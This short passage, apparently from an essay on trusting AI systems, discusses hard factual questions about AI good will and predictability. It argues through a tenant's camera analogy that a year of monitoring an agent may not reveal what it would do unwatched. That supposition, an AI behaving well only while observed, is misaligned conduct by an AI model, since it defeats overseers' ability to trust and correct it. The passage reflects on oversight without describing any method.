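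Other disputes are about facts concerning the system, such as whether an AI has anything like good will, whether it gives weight to the fact that people are counting on it, and whether its developers can predict and correct what it does. Some of these questions are very hard to answer. The answers may also differ between systems and change with each new version, so a claim that was true of AI in 2020 needs checking again.

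Watching a system closely may not answer these questions. A company that monitors everything its AI agent does is like the tenant who pointed a camera at the front door. The company may see the agent do the right thing for a year and still not know what it would do if the monitoring stopped.
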